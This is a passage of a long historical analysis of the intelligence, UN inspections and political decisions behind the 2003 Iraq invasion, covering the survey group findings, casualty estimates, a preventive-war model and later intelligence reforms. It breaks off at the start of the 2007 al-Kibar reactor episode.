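For chemical and biological weapons, Jervis's conclusion seems right. Without Curveball and the tanker trucks, the agencies would have known roughly what they knew at the end of the 1990s. They knew then that Iraq had made such weapons and had not fully accounted for them, but they had no direct evidence that any remained. The stocks could fit into a few buildings, and Iraq had secretly destroyed many of them in 1991. An analyst could honestly have said that Iraq might well have some left, but would have had no sound basis for saying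 that it had none.

The agencies could reasonably have judged that Iraq had probably not restarted its nuclear programme if they had decided that the tubes were for rockets and recognised the Niger papers as forgeries. Enriching uranium for a bomb requires a large plant, specialised imports and many trained people, so finding none of these is evidence against a programme. The purpose of the tubes was mostly a technical question, and the commission concluded that an even-handed reading of the prewar evidence suggested they were for rockets. The State Department had access to much the same intelligence and was not convinced that Iraq had restarted the programme.

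Saying "we do not know" would not have settled what to do, either. An official could say it while believing there was a 20 per cent or a 70 per cent chance that Iraq had the weapons. If ministers had lowered their threshold for war to 10 per cent, as in the earlier example, either figure would still have been enough. But a candid estimate would have shown them how few sources there were, and therefore how much they might learn from a few more months of inspections.

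### Were the analysts under pressure?

Both official inquiries said they found no evidence that political pressure changed the agencies' judgments. The Robb-Silberman commission reported that every analyst denied being swayed by such pressure. The Arms Control Association's *Commission Slams WMD Intelligence* reports that three Democratic senators disagreed, saying administration officials had pressed analysts by repeatedly sending them back to revise their conclusions.

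The Carnegie Endowment's *Intelligence Failures* (2004) argued that the shift in the agencies' judgments in 2002 suggested, but did not prove, undue influence. It pointed to Cheney's repeated visits to the CIA, officials' demands for raw intelligence, and a separate intelligence operation that political appointees had set up in the Pentagon. It also noted that the estimate was written unusually quickly and contained an unusual number of dissents.

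The last two points are weak. Congress had asked for the estimate before its vote, which explains the hurry, and the dissents show that some agencies felt able to disagree. The chronology also suggests that pressure was not the original cause. Analysts began to raise their estimate of Iraq's biological weapons in 2000, before Bush took office, because of Curveball's reports, and the CIA had decided before 11 September 2001 that the tubes were for centrifuges. Pressure could still have affected how firmly analysts stated these views in 2002, and whether anyone wanted to reconsider them.

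Neither inquiry had covered the whole question. The commission did not examine how policymakers had used the intelligence. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence postponed part of its work on the Pentagon operation and did not yet examine whether officials' public statements matched what the agencies had told them, which it left for a second phase. The White House showed the president's daily briefings on Iraq's weapons to the commission but refused to show them to the committee, so the committee could not fully judge what Bush had been told.

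Analysts' denials of pressure are better evidence against orders to change a conclusion than against self-censorship. The Energy Department's analyst said that nobody had pressed his department, but admitted in the same interview that it had not wanted to contradict the case for war. After the invasion, CIA analysts said their managers were slow to abandon Curveball partly because they worried about how doing so would look to the agency's leaders and to "downtown".

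Israeli intelligence also overestimated Iraq's arsenal, though it did not answer to the Bush administration. Shlomo Brom, a retired Israeli general, blamed a habit of punishing people for missed threats, which began after the surprise attack of 1973, according to a Carnegie Endowment summary of his criticism. He argued that analysts who predicted the worst would be treated as heroes if they were right and would escape blame if they were wrong, because everyone would be relieved. American analysts had the same reason to prefer a false alarm to a missed threat, since they had been criticised for failing to detect the 11 September plot a year before they wrote the estimate.

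## Resolution 1441 and the demand that Iraq prove its disarmament

On 8 November 2002, five weeks after the American agencies approved their estimate, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1441, which gave Iraq a last chance to show that it had disarmed. Iraq had announced on 16 September that inspectors could return "without conditions", according to the Arms Control Association's *Disarming Saddam*. The Bush administration called the offer stalling and asked the Council for stricter terms and for authority to use force if Iraq broke them. All fifteen members voted for stricter terms, but they disagreed about whether they had also authorised a war.

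### What the Council required

In the first paragraph of *Resolution 1441 (2002)*, the Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations under the 1991 ceasefire terms. In treaty law, a material breach is a violation serious enough to let the other parties suspend the agreement. The Council based its finding on Iraq's failure to cooperate with inspectors and to complete the disarmament steps it had accepted in 1991, so the Council did not need to know whether Iraq still had weapons. In the second paragraph, it gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply".

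Iraq had 30 days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its chemical, biological and nuclear programmes, its missiles and its drones, including any work it described as civilian. Under paragraph 4, false statements or omissions in the declaration and failure to cooperate fully would be a further material breach. The word "and" can mean that Iraq had to do both to be in further breach, or that either was enough.

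The inspectors could go anywhere without notice, including Saddam Hussein's palaces. They could stop all movement around a site and interview anyone in private, and could take interviewees and their families abroad. They had to start within 45 days and update the Council 60 days later. If Iraq obstructed them or failed to disarm, they had to report it at once, and the Council would then meet "in order to consider the situation". The Council ended by recalling that it had repeatedly warned Iraq of "serious consequences".

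These terms put the burden of proof on Iraq, where Rice had said in September it belonged. Even if inspectors found nothing, Iraq was not cleared, because it still had to give the Council a complete account of its programmes. This was reasonable, since Iraq knew what it had made and the inspectors did not.

But the declaration made later corrections risky for Iraq, because any new admission after December would show that the declaration had been incomplete. In January inspectors found 12 empty chemical rocket warheads in a storehouse, and Iraq then handed over four more from another depot. In February Iraq acknowledged that it had left out about 650 kilograms of imported growth medium, the nutrient used to grow bacteria. Officials could present each disclosure either as cooperation or as proof of an omission. The Council could have encouraged more disclosures by promising not to count prompt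 corrections against Iraq.

### Did the Council have to vote again?

The United States and Britain argued that they could use force without a second resolution. In 1990 the Council had authorised member states to use "all necessary means" to free Kuwait and restore peace in the region. They argued that the 1991 ceasefire had only suspended that authority, and that a material breach revived it. They also pointed out that Resolution 1441 required the Council to meet and consider a breach, but not to decide anything.

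France, Russia and China jointly stated on the day of the vote that the resolution excluded any automatic use of force. The American ambassador, John Negroponte, agreed that it contained no "hidden triggers", but said that it did not stop any member from acting to defend itself or to enforce earlier resolutions. The wording gives some support to each side. It did not require another vote before force was used, but paragraph 4 required any further breach to be reported to the Council "for assessment", which would be strange if any member could make the assessment alone. Britain's attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, advised on 7 March that there was a reasonable case for going to war without another vote, but that a second resolution was the safest legal course. Ten days later he told Parliament that the authority to use force existed.

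The United States, Britain and Spain proposed a second resolution on 24 February. On 7 March they added a deadline, under which Iraq would have failed its final opportunity unless the Council concluded by 17 March that it was cooperating fully. Any permanent member could have vetoed that conclusion, so an American or British veto would have been enough to put Iraq in default. France threatened to veto the draft resolution, and its sponsors withdrew it without a vote.

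### The missing bombs

The inspectors worked largely from material balances, which start with what a country made or bought and subtract what it used, destroyed or handed over. The remainder is "unaccounted for". The UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), which had replaced UNSCOM and was led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix, listed about 100 open questions of this kind in *Unresolved Disarmament Issues* (2003), grouped into 29 clusters. The table shows UNMOVIC's figures for aerial bombs and the two totals for wartime use that Blix gave the Council in January.

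| Aerial bombs for chemical or biological agents | Number |
|---|---|
| Production and purchases, 1983–1990 | Over 30,000 |
| Wartime use against Iran, according to Iraq's declaration | About 19,500 |
| Destruction under UN supervision | Over 2,000 filled and some 10,000 empty |
| Destruction by Iraq alone, which inspectors could not fully confirm | Some 2,000 empty |
| Loss in a fire, according to Iraq, also not fully confirmed | Some 450 filled with mustard agent |
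| Wartime use against Iran, according to an Iraqi air force document | About 13,000 |

Iraq's figures for bombs used, destroyed and lost add up to about 34,000, which roughly fits its total of "over 30,000". There is a gap only if the air force document, which put wartime use 6,526 bombs lower, is right. Iraq would then have ended the war with about 6,500 more bombs than it admitted, and Blix said these would have held around 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. That is at least twice the 100 to 500 tonnes that American intelligence thought Iraq probably had in total.

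However, the number was the difference between two sets of records, and nobody had seen the bombs. Iraq said that the officer who compiled the air force document in 1995 had no figures for three air bases, which had lost their records during an occupation in 1991. If crews from those bases dropped 6,500 bombs on Iran, that would account for the whole difference. UNMOVIC was still checking this explanation in March.

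Surviving bombs might not have been usable either. Iraqi-made sarin, a nerve agent, fell below Iraq's own minimum standard 3 to 12 months after production, although the inspectors found that mustard agent in Iraqi artillery shells was still highly pure after more than twelve years. Blix told the Council on 14 February that it "must not jump to the conclusion" that the missing agent existed, though he could not rule it out. The Carnegie Endowment later suggested that American analysts may have assumed that Iraq still had everything it could not prove it had destroyed.

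Even a full account of Iraq's imports of growth medium would not have cleared it. Iraq had imported about 43 tonnes, and UNMOVIC could account for the total to within a few per cent. But about 140 kilograms of one ingredient, yeast extract, is enough to make 7,000 litres of anthrax. That is about a third of 1 per cent of the imports, and Iraq said it had lost more than that to accident or theft. The White House relied on an older UNSCOM figure of 2,160 kilograms of missing medium, which it said was enough for 26,000 litres of anthrax. UNMOVIC concluded that further work on the yeast extract would not make the figures more exact.

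### From the declaration to 7 March

Iraq submitted its declaration of about 12,000 pages on 7 December, with many pages repeated from declarations of the 1990s. On 19 December Blix and Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that it was inadequate, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). Their teams had been back in Iraq since 27 November. By the time UNMOVIC left in March, it had carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that no inspector had visited before. The IAEA had made 218 visits to 141 sites by 7 March.

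On 27 January Blix told the Council that Iraq was giving access readily but did not seem to have genuinely accepted disarmament, "not even today". His report was the harshest of the series, and supporters of war quoted it widely. By 14 February he described Iraq as more active, and on 7 March he reported real disarmament. Iraq had tested its Al Samoud 2 missile to 183 kilometres, beyond the 150-kilometre limit, and UNMOVIC had ordered it to start destroying the missiles by 1 March. UN News' *Iraq destroys six more banned missiles* (2003) reported that Iraq had destroyed 16 within days of that deadline.

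The inspectors also tested what foreign intelligence services had told them. They used ground-penetrating radar to look for underground factories and found none. UNMOVIC had so far found no evidence of forbidden chemical or biological work between 1998 and 2002, though it warned that Iraq could have dismantled small or mobile plants before the inspectors arrived. It had followed up a few dozen intelligence tips without finding any weapons of mass destruction. If 30 tips each had an independent one-in-ten chance of leading to weapons, the chance that all 30 would fail was about 4 per cent. But many tips probably came from the same few sources, so they could easily all have been wrong together, which would have been a reason to doubt the sources. Blix told the Council on 7 March, in a speech that the Acronym Institute reproduced, that he would rather have twice as much good information about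 sites than twice as many inspectors.

The nuclear findings were clearer. ElBaradei reported the same day that after three months his inspectors had found "no evidence or plausible indication" that Iraq had revived its nuclear weapons programme. He also told the Council that the aluminium tubes were unlikely to be for centrifuges and that the Niger papers were forged. The inspections had therefore done most to weaken the claim that Iraq might soon have a nuclear bomb, which was the main reason for acting quickly.

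ElBaradei had asked in January for "a few months" to complete the nuclear work. On 7 March Blix said that the key remaining disarmament tasks would take "not years, nor weeks, but months", even if Iraq cooperated. He also called three months of inspections "not fully satisfactory", according to Britain's later Iraq Inquiry, but said that the decision belonged to the Council. He did not promise that more inspections would bring certainty, and inspectors would have had to keep monitoring Iraq afterwards. In December the Washington Institute, an American think tank, had warned that the work would probably take years and might not give a clear answer.

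### South Africa as the standard

American officials argued that Iraq's behaviour was itself evidence, because a government that wants to disarm can show that it has. Their main example was South Africa, which had secretly built six nuclear bombs. Rice made this case in January 2003, and Blix drew the same contrast between Iraq and South Africa four days later. President F.W. de Klerk had South Africa's bombs dismantled, the country joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991, and he disclosed the programme to parliament in 1993. South Africa let the IAEA visit any site and question the people who had worked there. The inspectors compared the enrichment plant's operating records with the remaining uranium and concluded that South Africa's account was consistent.

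South Africa's example shows that a state can dismantle weapons in secret and convince inspectors later, even if it destroyed many of its design documents before confessing. It also makes Iraq's conduct harder to excuse, because a government with nothing to hide could have given a fuller account of its specialists and suppliers. Iraq named fewer than 132 specialists from its entire chemical weapons programme, while UNMOVIC's files held over 325 from a single establishment. It also gave inadequate information about the suppliers of almost 500 missile-related imports.

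But South Africa had an easier case to prove. It had kept the highly enriched uranium from its bombs, and inspectors could weigh it. Iraq said it had burned, buried or poured away much of its stock, so it had little to show them. De Klerk also gained from confessing, because his country was ending its isolation and nobody was threatening to invade. Iraq had lied to inspectors for years, and each confession gave its enemies another reason to doubt the next.

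### Why Iraq could not clear itself

In early July 1991 Hussein Kamel, Saddam's son-in-law and the head of Iraq's weapons industries, ordered officials to destroy weapons without telling the inspectors. The officials also destroyed most of the records. To prove that it no longer had papers on the nerve agent VX, Iraq later gave inspectors handwritten notes recording spoken orders to get rid of those papers.

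In February 2003 Iraq began digging up a firing range where it said it had destroyed its biological bombs. By 3 March it had recovered eight complete bombs and 94 base plates. UNMOVIC doubted that the excavation could verify Iraq's claim, because the base plates looked the same whether a bomb had held biological or chemical agents, and nobody knew how many bombs Iraq had made. Iraq also offered to measure how much VX it had poured into the ground. The inspectors replied that the important question was whether Iraq had ever made VX pure and stable enough to store.

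Iraq also had reasons not to confess. Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Cheater's Dilemma* (2020) that revealing more about the old programmes would make the Council less likely to lift sanctions, but that continued denial would also keep the sanctions in place. In 1991 Iraqi scientists recommended telling the inspectors everything. Kamel decided to admit only what he thought foreigners already knew, and inspectors soon caught Iraq moving nuclear equipment. That October the CIA judged that Iraq was resisting mainly to keep its options for the future, not from fear of exposing its past. In a 2023 lecture Braut-Hegghammer called the concealment sensible at the time, but said that nobody seriously reconsidered it afterwards, even though Iraq was hiding less and less by 1995. Jafar, the nuclear scientist, later wrote that "one cover-up led to another, and another" (quoted in *Harrer on Iraqi WMD*,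 2020).

By 2002 Saddam was ordering his officials to cooperate, but many did not obey. Ministers spent hours pleading with their staff to believe the order was genuine. Some people had buried centrifuge designs in their gardens, hoping to sell them or waiting for the regime to fall. According to Braut-Hegghammer, even senior officials doubted Saddam when he told them there were no weapons. This evidence comes partly from the private papers of Iraqis who had reason to blame others, but she also used captured government records and the papers of UN inspectors.

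The Duelfer Report describes how staff of Iraq's biological programme dumped anthrax close to one of Saddam's palaces in 1991. They were too frightened of him to admit it, so in 2003 they were still giving inspectors a false account of where it had gone. UNMOVIC judged that Iraq had probably not destroyed its bulk anthrax at the time and place it claimed, and wrote of a "strong presumption" that about 10,000 litres "may still exist". The inspectors were right that the Iraqis were lying, but the Iraqis were concealing the dangerous way they had disposed of the anthrax rather than a remaining stock.

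Saddam's fear of Iran is the best-known explanation for his behaviour. In 2004 he told his American interrogator that he had worried more about revealing Iraq's weakness to Iran than about the American reaction to his keeping inspectors out. The Duelfer Report also concluded that he wanted Iran to remain unsure whether Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. This helps to explain the years without inspections better than the last few months before the war, when he let the inspectors in, declared that he had no such weapons and destroyed missiles that could have been useful against Iran. When his interrogators asked whether Iraq had been wrong not to disclose everything from the start, he called it a very good question and did not answer.

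### The army's deadline

More than 240,000 troops were waiting in the Gulf by 3 March, according to Arab News' *Iraq Disarmament Progresses as US Weighs Its War Options* (2003). Governments could not easily keep so large a force ready for months in borrowed bases. Commanders also expected chemical attacks, so soldiers would need heavy protective suits. They wanted to fight before the summer, when temperatures in southern Iraq pass 40°C and soldiers in those suits would quickly become exhausted. The commanders' belief that Iraq had chemical weapons therefore left inspectors less time to check whether it did.

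None of this depended on how close Iraq was to a nuclear bomb. American intelligence agencies thought a bomb made from Iraq's own uranium was years away, and inspectors were now visiting the places where Iraq might have tried to build one. Waiting until the autumn would have been expensive and politically awkward, but an attack would still have been possible then. In the earlier example, waiting for inspectors reduced the expected loss by 15 if the target was certain to remain within reach. To justify giving up the inspection, the delay would have had to cause a loss greater than 15, which is over a third of the loss from a wrongful strike.

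The best argument against giving the inspectors more time was that their progress depended on the threat of invasion. Iraq had readmitted them under that threat, and Blix acknowledged that the military pressure had helped. If the troops had gone home, Saddam might have stopped cooperating, and Washington might have struggled to assemble the force again. But keeping a smaller force in the Gulf and rotating its soldiers would have been costly but possible, so the risk of losing Iraq's cooperation was a weak reason to invade while that cooperation was improving. In February Blix had told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, that it would be absurd if 250,000 men invaded Iraq and found very little.

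The Council had also asked the inspectors for a precise list of what Iraq still had to do, partly so that nobody could keep adding demands. Blix presented the clusters document on 7 March. UNMOVIC's draft work programme (reproduced in Acronym Institute 2003) followed on 17 March, the day Bush gave Saddam 48 hours to leave Iraq. The inspectors flew out on 18 March, and the Council received the programme the next day.

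## The invasion, the search for weapons and the dispute over what caused the war

American and British forces invaded Iraq on 20 March 2003, two days after the inspectors left, and took Baghdad within three weeks. A special American unit followed the troops to suspected weapons sites and found no chemical or biological stocks. In May the Pentagon and the CIA created a larger body, the Iraq Survey Group, with about 1,600 staff from the United States, Britain and Australia. Charles Duelfer, a former UN inspector, took over the search in January 2004 and later described in *Finding the Truth* how it worked.

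American agencies had listed more than 500 possible weapons sites before the war. Looters had stripped many of them, and Iraqis who offered to reveal hidden weapons often just wanted a reward. The group learned more from people and records. It interviewed hundreds of Iraqis, compared their accounts, and used the oil ministry's files to trace how Saddam had spent his money. An FBI agent talked with Saddam for several hours a day over several months. The officials in custody feared prosecution and so had reason to play down their own part, but the group could check their stories against captured documents and each other's accounts, which no analyst could have done before the war.

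### What the Iraq Survey Group found

The group concluded that Iraq had no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons and no active nuclear weapons programme. The table draws on *Regime Strategic Intent*, the key findings of the Duelfer Report.

| Programme | What had happened to it | What remained | Time to restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Saddam ended it in 1991, and Iraq's ability to rebuild it steadily declined | Documents and equipment that two enrichment scientists had kept | Not given |
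| Chemical | Iraq destroyed its undeclared stock in 1991; no credible sign of later production | A few old, abandoned munitions | 3–6 months for mustard agent; up to 2 years for nerve agent, with imported ingredients |
| Biological | Iraq abandoned it around the end of 1995 | Some seed stocks, and possibly fragments of up to 25 bombs | Weeks to months for an elementary programme |
| Long-range missiles | No evidence that Iraq kept Scud-type missiles after 1991 | Missiles that exceeded the 150-kilometre limit, and designs for ranges of 400–1,000 kilometres | Not given |

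The group also discovered that Iraq's intelligence service had tested poisons, some of them on people, in secret laboratories that it never declared to the UN. The group found no evidence that these laboratories were making weapons for the army.

The search was incomplete, since Iraq had too much conventional ammunition for the group to examine all of it. Duelfer testified, RFE/RL reported, that he could not yet say whether Iraq had moved weapons materials abroad before the war, though he judged that it had kept no stocks. An addendum to the Duelfer Report, formally the *Comprehensive Report of the Special Advisor to the DCI on Iraq's WMD* (2004), examined rumours of a transfer to Syria and judged an official transfer unlikely. The *New York Times* reported in 2014 that American troops had come across roughly 5,000 old chemical shells, warheads and bombs between 2004 and 2011, and that some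 of the soldiers who handled them were injured. Iraq had made these weapons before 1991, so they did not come from the renewed production that the agencies had described in 2002.

The group's most disputed finding was that Saddam intended to resume his weapons programmes once the UN lifted sanctions. It found no written plan to do so and no group of officials working on one. Saddam's lieutenants said they understood his wishes from knowing him for years and from occasional remarks he made. Duelfer argued that analysts should not expect documents, because Saddam often did not record sensitive decisions and his officials survived by anticipating what he wanted. He may well have been right, but his argument has the same weakness as the prewar belief that Iraq had hidden its weapons perfectly, because a lack of evidence could never count against either. The officials' testimony is good evidence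 that they expected a restart, but weaker evidence that Saddam had decided on one or of when it would have begun.

Salon (2004) reported that Tony Blair accepted there had been no stockpiles ready for use, but said the report showed that "sanctions were not working". He was partly right, since Iraq had raised more than $11 billion outside the UN's approved channels and by the end of 1999 was close to escaping sanctions in practice. But Saddam had held off restarting his programmes because he wanted sanctions lifted. According to Duelfer, the approach of war had stopped the erosion of sanctions by the end of 2002. Saddam's intentions were therefore a reason to keep inspectors in Iraq for years, but they did not require action by March 2003.

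### What the error cost

Estimates of the dead differ partly because they count different things. Some cover only violent deaths, while others measure "excess deaths", meaning deaths from any cause beyond the number expected at the prewar death rate. *Mortality in Iraq Associated with the 2003–2011 War and Occupation* (Hagopian, Flaxman and colleagues, 2013) estimated excess deaths from a survey of 2,000 households, then added an allowance for families who had fled. *The 2003 Iraq War and Avoidable Death Toll* (Rawaf, 2013) described the resulting total as close to half a million. *Blood and Treasure* (Costs of War project, Brown University) covers Syria as well as Iraq. The Iraq Body Count project compiles reports of individual deaths.

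| Source | Period | Estimate | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq Body Count | 2003–2023 | About 300,000 | Recorded violent deaths in Iraq, including combatants |
| Hagopian and colleagues | 2003–2011 | About 405,000 (range 48,000–751,000), before the allowance for families who fled | Excess deaths in Iraq from all causes |
| *Blood and Treasure* | 2003–2023 | 550,000–580,000 | People killed in Iraq and Syria |

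The best-supported estimate of violent deaths in Iraq is about 300,000. *The violent death toll from the Iraq War* (Spagat, 2024) compares Iraq Body Count's records with six surveys. It rejects three surveys as seriously flawed and finds that Iraq Body Count's total, with combatants included, lies in the middle of the remaining estimates. The dead include about 4,500 American and 179 British service personnel. Insurgents, militias and later the Islamic State did much of the killing, and nobody knows how many Iraqis would have died under Saddam, so the total does not measure how many deaths the invasion alone caused.

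*Blood and Treasure* puts the American budgetary cost at $2.89 trillion. About $1.79 trillion of that was incurred by 2023, and most of the rest is for future veterans' care until 2050. In December 2002 the White House budget director had suggested a cost of $50 billion to $60 billion. The $1.79 trillion alone is about thirty times the top of his range, though it includes the campaign against the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria.

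### How an unarmed state can be a rational target

In Debs and Monteiro's model of preventive war, described earlier, a government can attack an unarmed state without misreading any evidence. Their account differs from the simplest explanation of the war, which is that American leaders believed something false and accurate intelligence would have prevented the war.

They start with a strong state and a weaker one that may secretly invest in weapons. The weapons take time to build, but once finished they will cause a large and sudden shift in power. If that shift would harm the strong state more than a war would, it wants to strike before the weapons are ready; otherwise it has no reason to attack. If it could see every investment, there would be no war, because the weaker state would expect an attack and would not invest. When the strong state cannot reliably detect investment, the weaker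 one may hope to finish its weapons unnoticed. The strong state knows this, and may attack even though it has detected nothing.

A simplified version with numbers shows how this works. Suppose a war costs the strong state 20, whether or not the weapons exist, and a rival's finished weapon would cost it 100. Attacking pays once the probability of a programme exceeds 20/100, or 0.2. For the weaker state, suppose that arming costs 10, a finished weapon is worth 60, and being attacked costs 140. If the strong state has a one-in-four chance of detecting the programme, and attacks only when it does, the weaker state's expected gain from arming is:

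0.75 × 60 − 0.25 × 140 − 10 = 0

With any better chance of detection, the weaker state expects to lose by arming, and peace holds. If the chance of detection is only one in ten, the gain from arming rises to 30, so the weaker state is tempted. But if it always armed, the strong state would always attack, and the weaker state would then lose by arming. Neither side can therefore settle on a fixed policy. The weaker state arms just often enough that the strong state, having seen nothing, puts the chance of a hidden programme at 0.2. The strong state then attacks some of the time, and four out of five of these attacks hit a country that was not arming. When a war looks easier, the strong state needs less suspicion to start one, and more of its attacks hit a country that was not arming. If the war cost only 10, the figure would be nine out of ten.

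In the model, whether there is peace or war therefore depends on how well the strong state can observe investment, given what the weaker state stands to gain and lose. Debs and Monteiro argue that in 2003 the United States feared the effects of a nuclear Iraq, expected to win easily, and could not be confident of detecting a programme in time. On their reading, the war might have happened even if the agencies had admitted in their estimate how little they knew.

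An assessment from September 2002 supports them particularly well. The intelligence director of the Joint Staff, which serves America's senior military commanders, sent it to Rumsfeld to set out what the United States did not know about Iraq's weapons. The director put American knowledge of different parts of the programmes at between zero and about 75 per cent, and warned that the assessments relied heavily on assumptions. Rumsfeld forwarded the document to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff with the comment "It is big", so he, at least, knew about the gaps before the war. The budget director's estimate also fits the model, since it shows that officials expected a cheap war.

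The nuclear timetable fits the model less well, because the shift in power was close only if Iraq could buy fissile material. The inspectors' return had also improved observation, and Saddam stood to lose his country and his life if they found an enrichment plant, both of which favour peace in the model. Debs and Monteiro could answer that Washington did not trust the inspectors to find a well-hidden programme or expect Iraq to tolerate them for long. But then their explanation depends on why American leaders gave so little weight to the inspectors' reports.

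### Evidence that the decision came first

One explanation for the war is that American leaders had already decided to remove Saddam. Regime change had been official American policy since Congress passed the Iraq Liberation Act in 1998, though the act did not authorise an invasion. Bush asked Rumsfeld to work on a war plan in November 2001, almost a year before the intelligence agencies wrote their estimate.

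The best-known document is the Downing Street memo, the minutes of a meeting that Blair held on 23 July 2002. Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service, had just returned from Washington. He reported that officials there now saw war as inevitable, and that "the intelligence and facts were being fixed around the policy". Jack Straw, the foreign secretary, thought the case was thin, because Iraq's weapons capability was less than that of Libya, North Korea or Iran. Bush and Blair met on 31 January 2003, four days after Blix gave the Security Council his first full report. The record of that meeting is more direct evidence, because Bush was there. According to press accounts of it, the two men discussed 10 March as the start of the bombing, and the British note-taker wrote that diplomacy had to fit around the military planning.

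Officials also presented evidence selectively in public. Cirincione (2005), in *Tortured Truths*, traced the claim that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda to Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, a prisoner who made it under torture in Egypt. The Defense Intelligence Agency had concluded in February 2002 that he was probably misleading his questioners on purpose, but Bush and Cheney kept using his statements. Rice said in September 2002 that Iraq's aluminium tubes were "only really suited for nuclear weapons programs", although the government's nuclear experts had told her staff that the tubes were probably for rockets.

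Ahsan Butt, a political scientist, argued in 2019 that the United States invaded Iraq to show its power after the humiliation of 11 September, and that defeating the Taliban had been too easy to demonstrate that power. Rumsfeld had written in July 2001 that a major success in Iraq would "enhance U.S. credibility and influence throughout the region". Butt's argument explains why the United States attacked Iraq and not North Korea, whose nuclear programme was further along, but so does the danger of North Korean retaliation against Seoul. Bush's decision to go to the UN is harder for Butt to explain, because it gave Saddam a chance, however small, to avoid the war by complying.

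The Downing Street minutes also contain evidence against the idea that leaders knew Iraq was unarmed. Participants asked what would happen if Saddam used weapons of mass destruction on the first day. American planners had prepared a unit to secure the weapons, and their soldiers carried protective suits into the desert. These precautions suggest that the planners sincerely believed the weapons existed, but that belief was not necessarily the reason for war. Paul Wolfowitz, Rumsfeld's deputy, told *Vanity Fair* in May 2003 that officials had settled on weapons of mass destruction as "the one issue that everyone could agree on". He listed Iraq's support for terrorism and Saddam's treatment of his own people as further concerns.

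### Leffler's account of fear

The historian Melvyn Leffler gave a more sympathetic account in *Confronting Saddam Hussein* (2023), based on interviews with many of the senior officials and on British papers released by the Iraq Inquiry. In his telling, Bush came to office without a plan to invade. The attacks of 11 September, the anthrax letters that followed and a stream of alarming intelligence reports left him afraid of failing to prevent another attack. He thought the United States was powerful enough to remove the danger, and overconfidence made him careless about what would come after. Leffler describes Bush's policy in 2002 as coercive diplomacy, threatening war in the hope of disarming Iraq without one. Bush and his advisers never settled whether Saddam could stay in power if he disarmed.

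Bush's choice to seek Resolution 1441 and the urgency of the reports he was reading both support Leffler. The interviews are weaker evidence, because officials who started a disastrous war have an obvious reason to remember being frightened for the public instead of eager to show strength. Fear cannot explain everything about early 2003, when inspectors were undermining the most frightening claim.

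Leffler's account is persuasive for the months after 11 September, but by the end of January 2003 the decision to go to war no longer seems to have depended on evidence about weapons. If it had, the inspectors' nuclear findings should at least have led Washington to commission a new estimate before the invasion, and they did not.

### What a higher standard of proof could have done

These explanations lead to different conclusions about requiring stronger evidence before an attack. If Debs and Monteiro are right, a stricter standard would have prevented the war but increased the risk of missing a real weapons programme. If Bush acted mainly from fear, he would have been tempted to relax any standard as soon as it stood in the way of an attack. If he had already decided to remove Saddam, a stricter standard would have changed what officials said in public but not the decision. They could have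 looked for more convincing evidence or argued for the war on other grounds.

A higher standard of evidence might still have prevented the war if Congress, whose consent Bush needed, had applied it. Karl Rove, Bush's chief political adviser, wrote in his 2010 memoir that he doubted the war would have happened without the belief in weapons of mass destruction, because Congress would probably not have voted for it. Rove had no obvious reason to concede this. If he was right, the belief was necessary for the war even if it was not the main motive. But Congress did not examine the evidence closely. The *Washington Post* reported in 2004 that no more than six senators had read beyond the summary of the October 2002 estimate.

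Blair could also have insisted on more evidence, but he weakened his position early, writing to Bush on 28 July 2002, "I will be with you, whatever." The Iraq Inquiry, led by Sir John Chilcot, reported in July 2016 that Britain had joined the invasion "before the peaceful options for disarmament had been exhausted". Chilcot said that war might have become necessary at some point, but that in March 2003 Saddam posed no imminent threat, containment could have continued for some time, and most of the Security Council wanted inspections to go on. The inquiry also found that neither Britain's intelligence assessors nor its policymakers had ever examined the possibility that Iraq had no such weapons. Its verdict on peaceful options covers the British decision, and the United States has held no comparable inquiry into how Bush decided on war.

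### The reforms after 2004

American reforms dealt mostly with the analysts. In December 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to oversee the intelligence agencies, and required the director to make someone responsible for alternative analysis, in which a team argues against the prevailing view. In 2007 the director issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, whose 2015 version is the *Analytic Standards* described earlier. The directive requires analysts to describe how good their sources are, explain their uncertainties, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and say when a judgment has changed.

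New rules also covered intelligence sources. *Case Study* had criticised the lack of a uniform requirement to recall reports from a source who turned out to be a fabricator. That gap had allowed a discredited exile's story to reach Powell's speech. By 2007 the heads of the agencies that collected intelligence had to submit formal assessments of the sources behind each National Intelligence Estimate, and each estimate had to include an explanation of its terms for likelihood and confidence.

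The source checks would probably have helped the most in 2002, because a formal review would have exposed the doubts about Curveball. Confidence ratings alone would have achieved little, because the 2002 estimate already included them.

The intelligence agencies' judgments can restrain a president, at least when they are public. In an estimate published in December 2007, the agencies judged with high confidence that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in 2003. Bush complained in his memoirs that this had "tied my hands on the military side", because he could not have explained an attack on a programme that his own agencies said was inactive.

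## Al-Kibar, 2007: Washington's refusal and Israel's strike

In the summer of 2007, a few months before US intelligence agencies published their estimate on Iran, Bush refused Israel's request that the United States bomb a building at al-Kibar in eastern Syria. The agencies had high confidence that the building was a nuclear reactor but low confidence that it was part of a weapons programme. Israel had much the same evidence and destroyed the building on 6 September.

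### From suspicion to photographs

The CIA began collecting vague reports of nuclear dealings between Syria and North Korea in 2001, according to *Ex-CIA director*, Ynet's interview with Michael Hayden, who ran the agency from 2006 to 2009. In 2004 American analysts noticed a building near the Euphrates that they could not explain, and labelled it "enigmatic". The same year the National Security Agency intercepted messages from the area to North Korea, in a code the Americans could not break. Vice-President Cheney kept asking about North Korean nuclear officials travelling to Syria. Abrams, Cohen and Edelman (2011), who had served in the administration, recalled in *The Right Call on the Syrian Threat* that analysts had low confidence that there was any nuclear cooperation between the two countries.

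Syria hid the project well. Muhammad Suleiman, a general close to President Bashar al-Assad, ran it outside the regular defence establishment and sent messages by motorcycle in wax-sealed envelopes. Even the army's chief of staff did not know about the reactor. Amos Yadlin, then head of Israeli military intelligence, put Israel's knowledge of Syria's nuclear activity in 2006 at "5 or 6 out of 100" in a television interview quoted in Al Majalla's *Inside Assad's nuclear secrets* (2026).

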